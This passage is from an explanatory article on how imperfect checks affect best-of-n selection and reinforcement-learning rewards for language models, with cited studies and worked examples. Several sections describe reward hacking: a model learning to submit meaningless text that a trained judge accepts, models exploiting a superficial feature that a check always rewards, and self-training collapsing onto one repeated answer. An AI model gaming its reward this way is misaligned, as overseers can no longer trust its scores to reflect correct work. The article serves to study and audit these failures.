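If a check returns scores, the system can submit the highest-scoring sample. With enough samples, the success rate approaches the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct, rather than the share correct among all outputs above a threshold.

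Selecting outputs for high judge scores can help or hurt. At the invented rates given earlier, the model judge would give a score of 9 or 10 to 180 correct and 35 wrong candidates from the worked example. Accepting only those candidates gives a precision of 83.7%, compared with 65.9% for accepting every score of 7 or more.

But suppose that only 17 of those 215 candidates scored 10, and that 14 of the 17 were wrong because they contained a rare kind of mistake that the judge scores highly. With five samples, the system would rarely have a candidate that scored 10, and it would submit a correct answer about 68% of the time. With a hundred samples, it would usually have one, and its success rate would fall to about 31%. As the number of samples grows further, the rate approaches 3 out of 17, or 18%. A team that labelled 100 ordinary candidates would expect only one or two scores of 10, so it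 could easily miss the problem.

In Iyengar's results on real data, the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver was right 86% to 93% of the time on the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by model judges' verdicts. But on GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, slightly less often than the answer chosen by a single judge's verdict.

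For software patches, choosing the patch that the R2E-Gym judge scored highest beat using the best fixed threshold by 4.4 percentage points at 16 attempts. Part of that advantage comes from always submitting something, since the comparison counts an empty submission as a failure. The advantage therefore matters less to a team that would rather submit nothing than a wrong patch.

### Stronger generators

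A change in the generator can also change the samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when they come from a weak model than from a strong one. Iyengar found that wrong programs are more likely to pass when they come from a strong model. These findings are compatible because the first is a rate among passing programs and the second is a rate among wrong programs.

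Suppose, for illustration, that a weak and a strong model have the F that Iyengar measured for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o on HumanEval, 1.5% and 31%. Suppose also that they solve 10% and 87% of problems, and that the tests accept every correct program:

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong | 900 | 130 |
| Wrong but accepted | 14 | 40 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

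The strong model has a much higher F, but most of its accepted programs are correct because it makes so few mistakes.

F rose consistently with accuracy. Iyengar's rankings of models by the two measures had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. This is probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes involve unusual cases, which small test suites tend to omit.

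For checks that return scores, Iyengar found that a larger model's wrong answers pass more often largely because the same threshold is used for both generators. Nineteen reward models scored answers to MATH-500 from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

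The larger model's answers received higher scores whether they were right or wrong, so a higher threshold corrected for the difference. This evidence covers only two generators from one family. Finding the new threshold also requires labelled answers from the new generator, and a test that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust.

### Training a generator on a check's verdicts

Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn above-average rewards more likely. If the check supplies the reward, training favours correct answers only to the extent that the check does.

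Suppose first that the check's mistakes are random. A correct response earns an average reward of T, and a wrong one earns F. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that the sign of T − F determines the direction of learning. If it is positive, correct responses become more common, and the errors mainly slow this down. If it is negative, wrong responses take over.

Models can learn from rewards of this kind even when many of them are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a different model collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were reversed. In an experiment on code, false accepts did more damage than false rejects even when T − F was the same.

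A check's mistakes are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern. Suppose 1% of a generator's wrong responses have a feature that always makes the check accept them. This adds at most one percentage point to F, so a team might ignore it. But if training led the generator to give every response that feature, F would rise to 100%. Every response would then earn the full reward, whereas only 42.5% of the candidates in the worked example pass.

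In a controlled arithmetic experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with a check that accepted any response with a certain superficial feature reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound check. When the check accepted responses with a feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A team therefore needs to know how common a mistake is at the start and whether the model can produce it often enough to learn from the reward.

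#### A test with real, incomplete tests

Not every weakness leads to such a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 MBPP problems. Some runs used the benchmark's original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and others used about a hundred generated tests per problem.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained with the larger sets of tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than models trained with the original tests. The data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

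Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from the main model's runs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger sets. About 48% were actually wrong. The rest apparently failed because the larger tests were too strict or faulty. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and untrained models made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to make more of them.

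This is good evidence that incomplete tests can be harmless at small scale. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. Larger models trained for longer have more opportunity to learn to produce wrong outputs that a check accepts.

The study also offers a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. These counts predicted where the false rewards later appeared, with a correlation of 0.80.

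### Rules and model judges as rewards

For mathematics problems with known answers, the reward can come from a model judge or from a rule-based check, which uses fixed rules to compare the model's final answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates both, first on fixed sets of answers and then as training rewards.

On the fixed sets, more than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checks accepted were correct, but T averaged only 86%. T was lower for harder problems and for stronger models, whose correct answers often took forms that the rules didn't recognise.

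The researchers then combined the two kinds of check. The judge saw only the answers that the rules rejected, so an answer passed if either check accepted it. They trained the same model with different rewards:

| Reward | Best average score on six benchmarks | What happened in longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% | Reward stayed close to true accuracy |
| Rules, then a general-purpose judge | 57.3% | Reward stayed close to true accuracy |
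| Rules, then the same judge after extra training as a judge | 55.6% | Reward rose while true accuracy collapsed |

On the fixed answers, the specially trained judge had looked better than the general-purpose one. Among answers the rules had rejected, the extra training raised its T from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained had learned to submit meaningless text that this judge accepted. An ordinary set of answers would contain little text of that kind, so the earlier measurements could not reveal the weakness.

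The general-purpose judge wasn't safe either, because it accepted simple deceptive answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find them. Another judge, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed reliable throughout training. But it also had twice as many parameters, so the result doesn't show that skipping the reasoning made the difference.

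Other studies also find that accuracy on a fixed set is a rough guide at best. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), coding models trained on two different judges' verdicts scored 0.704 and 0.871 on real tests. The researchers note that a judge can accept nearly all correct programs and still be a poor reward, though they ran each judge only once. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing a rule-based check with a far more accurate judge improved one model by only 0.8 points.

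The choice between rule-based and judge-based rewards matters most when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between the two on problems with mostly numerical answers, but a large one when the answers were complex mathematical expressions. Rules seem safer for numbers, while a judge may be necessary for formulas with many equivalent forms.

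### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also supply its own reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every answer that matched its most common one.

At first, rewarding the answers that matched the most common one worked about as well as training on the correct answers. One reason is that most of the rewards can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose all 32 answers to a problem are wrong and the most common one appears five times. The method wrongly rewards those five but correctly gives nothing to the other 27. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

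As the model becomes more consistent, all 32 answers can agree on the same mistake, which makes all 32 rewards wrong. On the largest and hardest set of problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when it peaks. Checking majority answers with a proof in Lean can also help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this worked almost exactly as well as training on the correct answers.

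### Averaging scores or requiring every check to pass

When several checks supply one reward, the way they are combined affects what the model learns. Suppose a reward gives a weight of 0.4 to correctness and 0.3 each to clarity and good comments:

| Response | Weighted average | Zero unless correct, otherwise the average | All three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but clear and well commented | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
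| Correct, but unclear and without comments | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correct, clear and well commented | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a weighted average, the wrong response scores higher than the correct but unclear one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in rewards based on lists of criteria, where a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. If clarity is easier to learn than correctness, training will tend to improve clarity first. A system that submits the highest-scoring sample would also choose the wrong response over the unclear one.

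Requiring every check to pass removes this incentive, but it can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all of its responses to a problem earn zero, none is better than average. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a compromise like the one in the middle column. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted average.

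An experiment on counterexamples shows a less obvious effect of partial credit. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition from each of several thousand theorem statements, which usually makes the theorem false. They trained a small model to find examples that meet the remaining conditions but make the conclusion false.

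One reward for finding counterexamples gave partial credit. An example that met a theorem's conditions without breaking its conclusion could earn 0.35, while giving up was penalised by 0.20. The other reward gave credit only for breaking the conclusion, and gave zero both for a readable attempt that failed and for giving up. Over four training runs, models trained with the two rewards found valid counterexamples at similar rates, 49% with partial credit and 46% without. But on true theorems, which have no counterexamples, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 33% as true, compared with 66% for the other.

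Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit, which gave a failed attempt a higher reward than giving up. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the other reward also removed the penalty for giving up. The difference was also small and inconsistent when they asked the models directly whether each theorem was true.

### Auditing the whole procedure

All these effects can make a procedure less reliable than its separate checks suggest, so a team should measure the procedure as it will actually run. It can have people label separate random samples of accepted and rejected outputs.

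In the worked example, the tests accept 425 of the thousand candidates. Suppose reviewers label 100 accepted and 100 rejected candidates, and find that 67 and 3 of them, respectively, are correct. The team can scale these results up:

- Correct and accepted: 67% of 425, or about 285.
- Correct but rejected: 3% of 575, or about 17.
- T is therefore about 285/302, or 94%.
- F is about 140/698, or 20%.

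The estimates are rough. The 95% interval is 57% to 75% for the precision and 1% to 8% for the share of rejected candidates that are correct. The second interval alone is wide enough to move T between about 85% and 98%.

If the procedure selects one answer from many, the sample of accepted answers should contain only those it finally submits. Labelling every answer that passed the check would hide the effect of hard tasks and of any rare mistakes that get the highest scores.

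Zouak and colleagues audited their counterexample checks in this way, using 177 answers from trained models. A person with graduate-level training confirmed 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections. The precision is therefore about 98% (95% interval roughly 93% to 99%).

The paper calls the remaining 2% a false accept rate, but it is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not F. Calculating F also requires the overall acceptance rate, which was roughly 35% to 50% for the trained models' answers. This implies an F of 1% to 2% and a T of 95% to 97%. If the checks had accepted only 5% of answers, the same audit would imply a T of about 66%, because rejections would far outnumber acceptances and even a small share of correct answers among them would lower T considerably.

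The answers came from models that had mostly been trained against these checks, so the audit was also a fair test of whether the models had learned to pass them with bad answers. It found no sign that they had. The audit's main weakness is that one of the paper's authors did all the labelling.

The audit also revealed a problem outside the checks that testing their code alone would have missed. One theorem was still true after the researchers removed a condition, so the model was right not to offer a counterexample, but the procedure counted this as a failure.

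### Planning from a labelled pilot

A team can also use labelled outputs to choose a procedure in advance. Iyengar's planning method starts with a pilot that collects several samples per task, with labels and the check's verdicts. It uses these to estimate how difficulty and error rates vary across tasks, then predicts the success of each combination of generators, number of samples, judge calls and thresholds.

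Iyengar tested the plans on tasks that were not in the pilot. In each setting, the best version of the method came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting. For software patches, the method used no judge when there was one attempt, a judge with a lenient threshold when there were two, and a stricter threshold when there were four or more. This fits the selection formula, because wrongly rejecting a correct patch does less harm when there are other attempts.

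The pilot was more reliable for comparing plans than for predicting a particular success rate. On one set of mathematics problems with a simulated check, the largest prediction errors averaged 11 points, but the chosen plans were only about half a point below the best. Most of the error shifted the predictions for every plan in the same direction, so it didn't change their order.

A "small" pilot can still require many labels. The pilot for those mathematics problems covered 64 tasks, with 32 samples per task from each of five generators, or 10,240 samples in total. Labeling that many samples takes little effort when a computer can compare answers with a key, but a lot when an expert has to read every patch or proof.

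The pilot must also come from the generator that the team will use, so a new model needs a new pilot. When Iyengar used the oldest coding systems in a collection to predict how many problems the later ones would solve, small pilots gave estimates that were far too low. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the check's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and end of training, because training produces a new generator.
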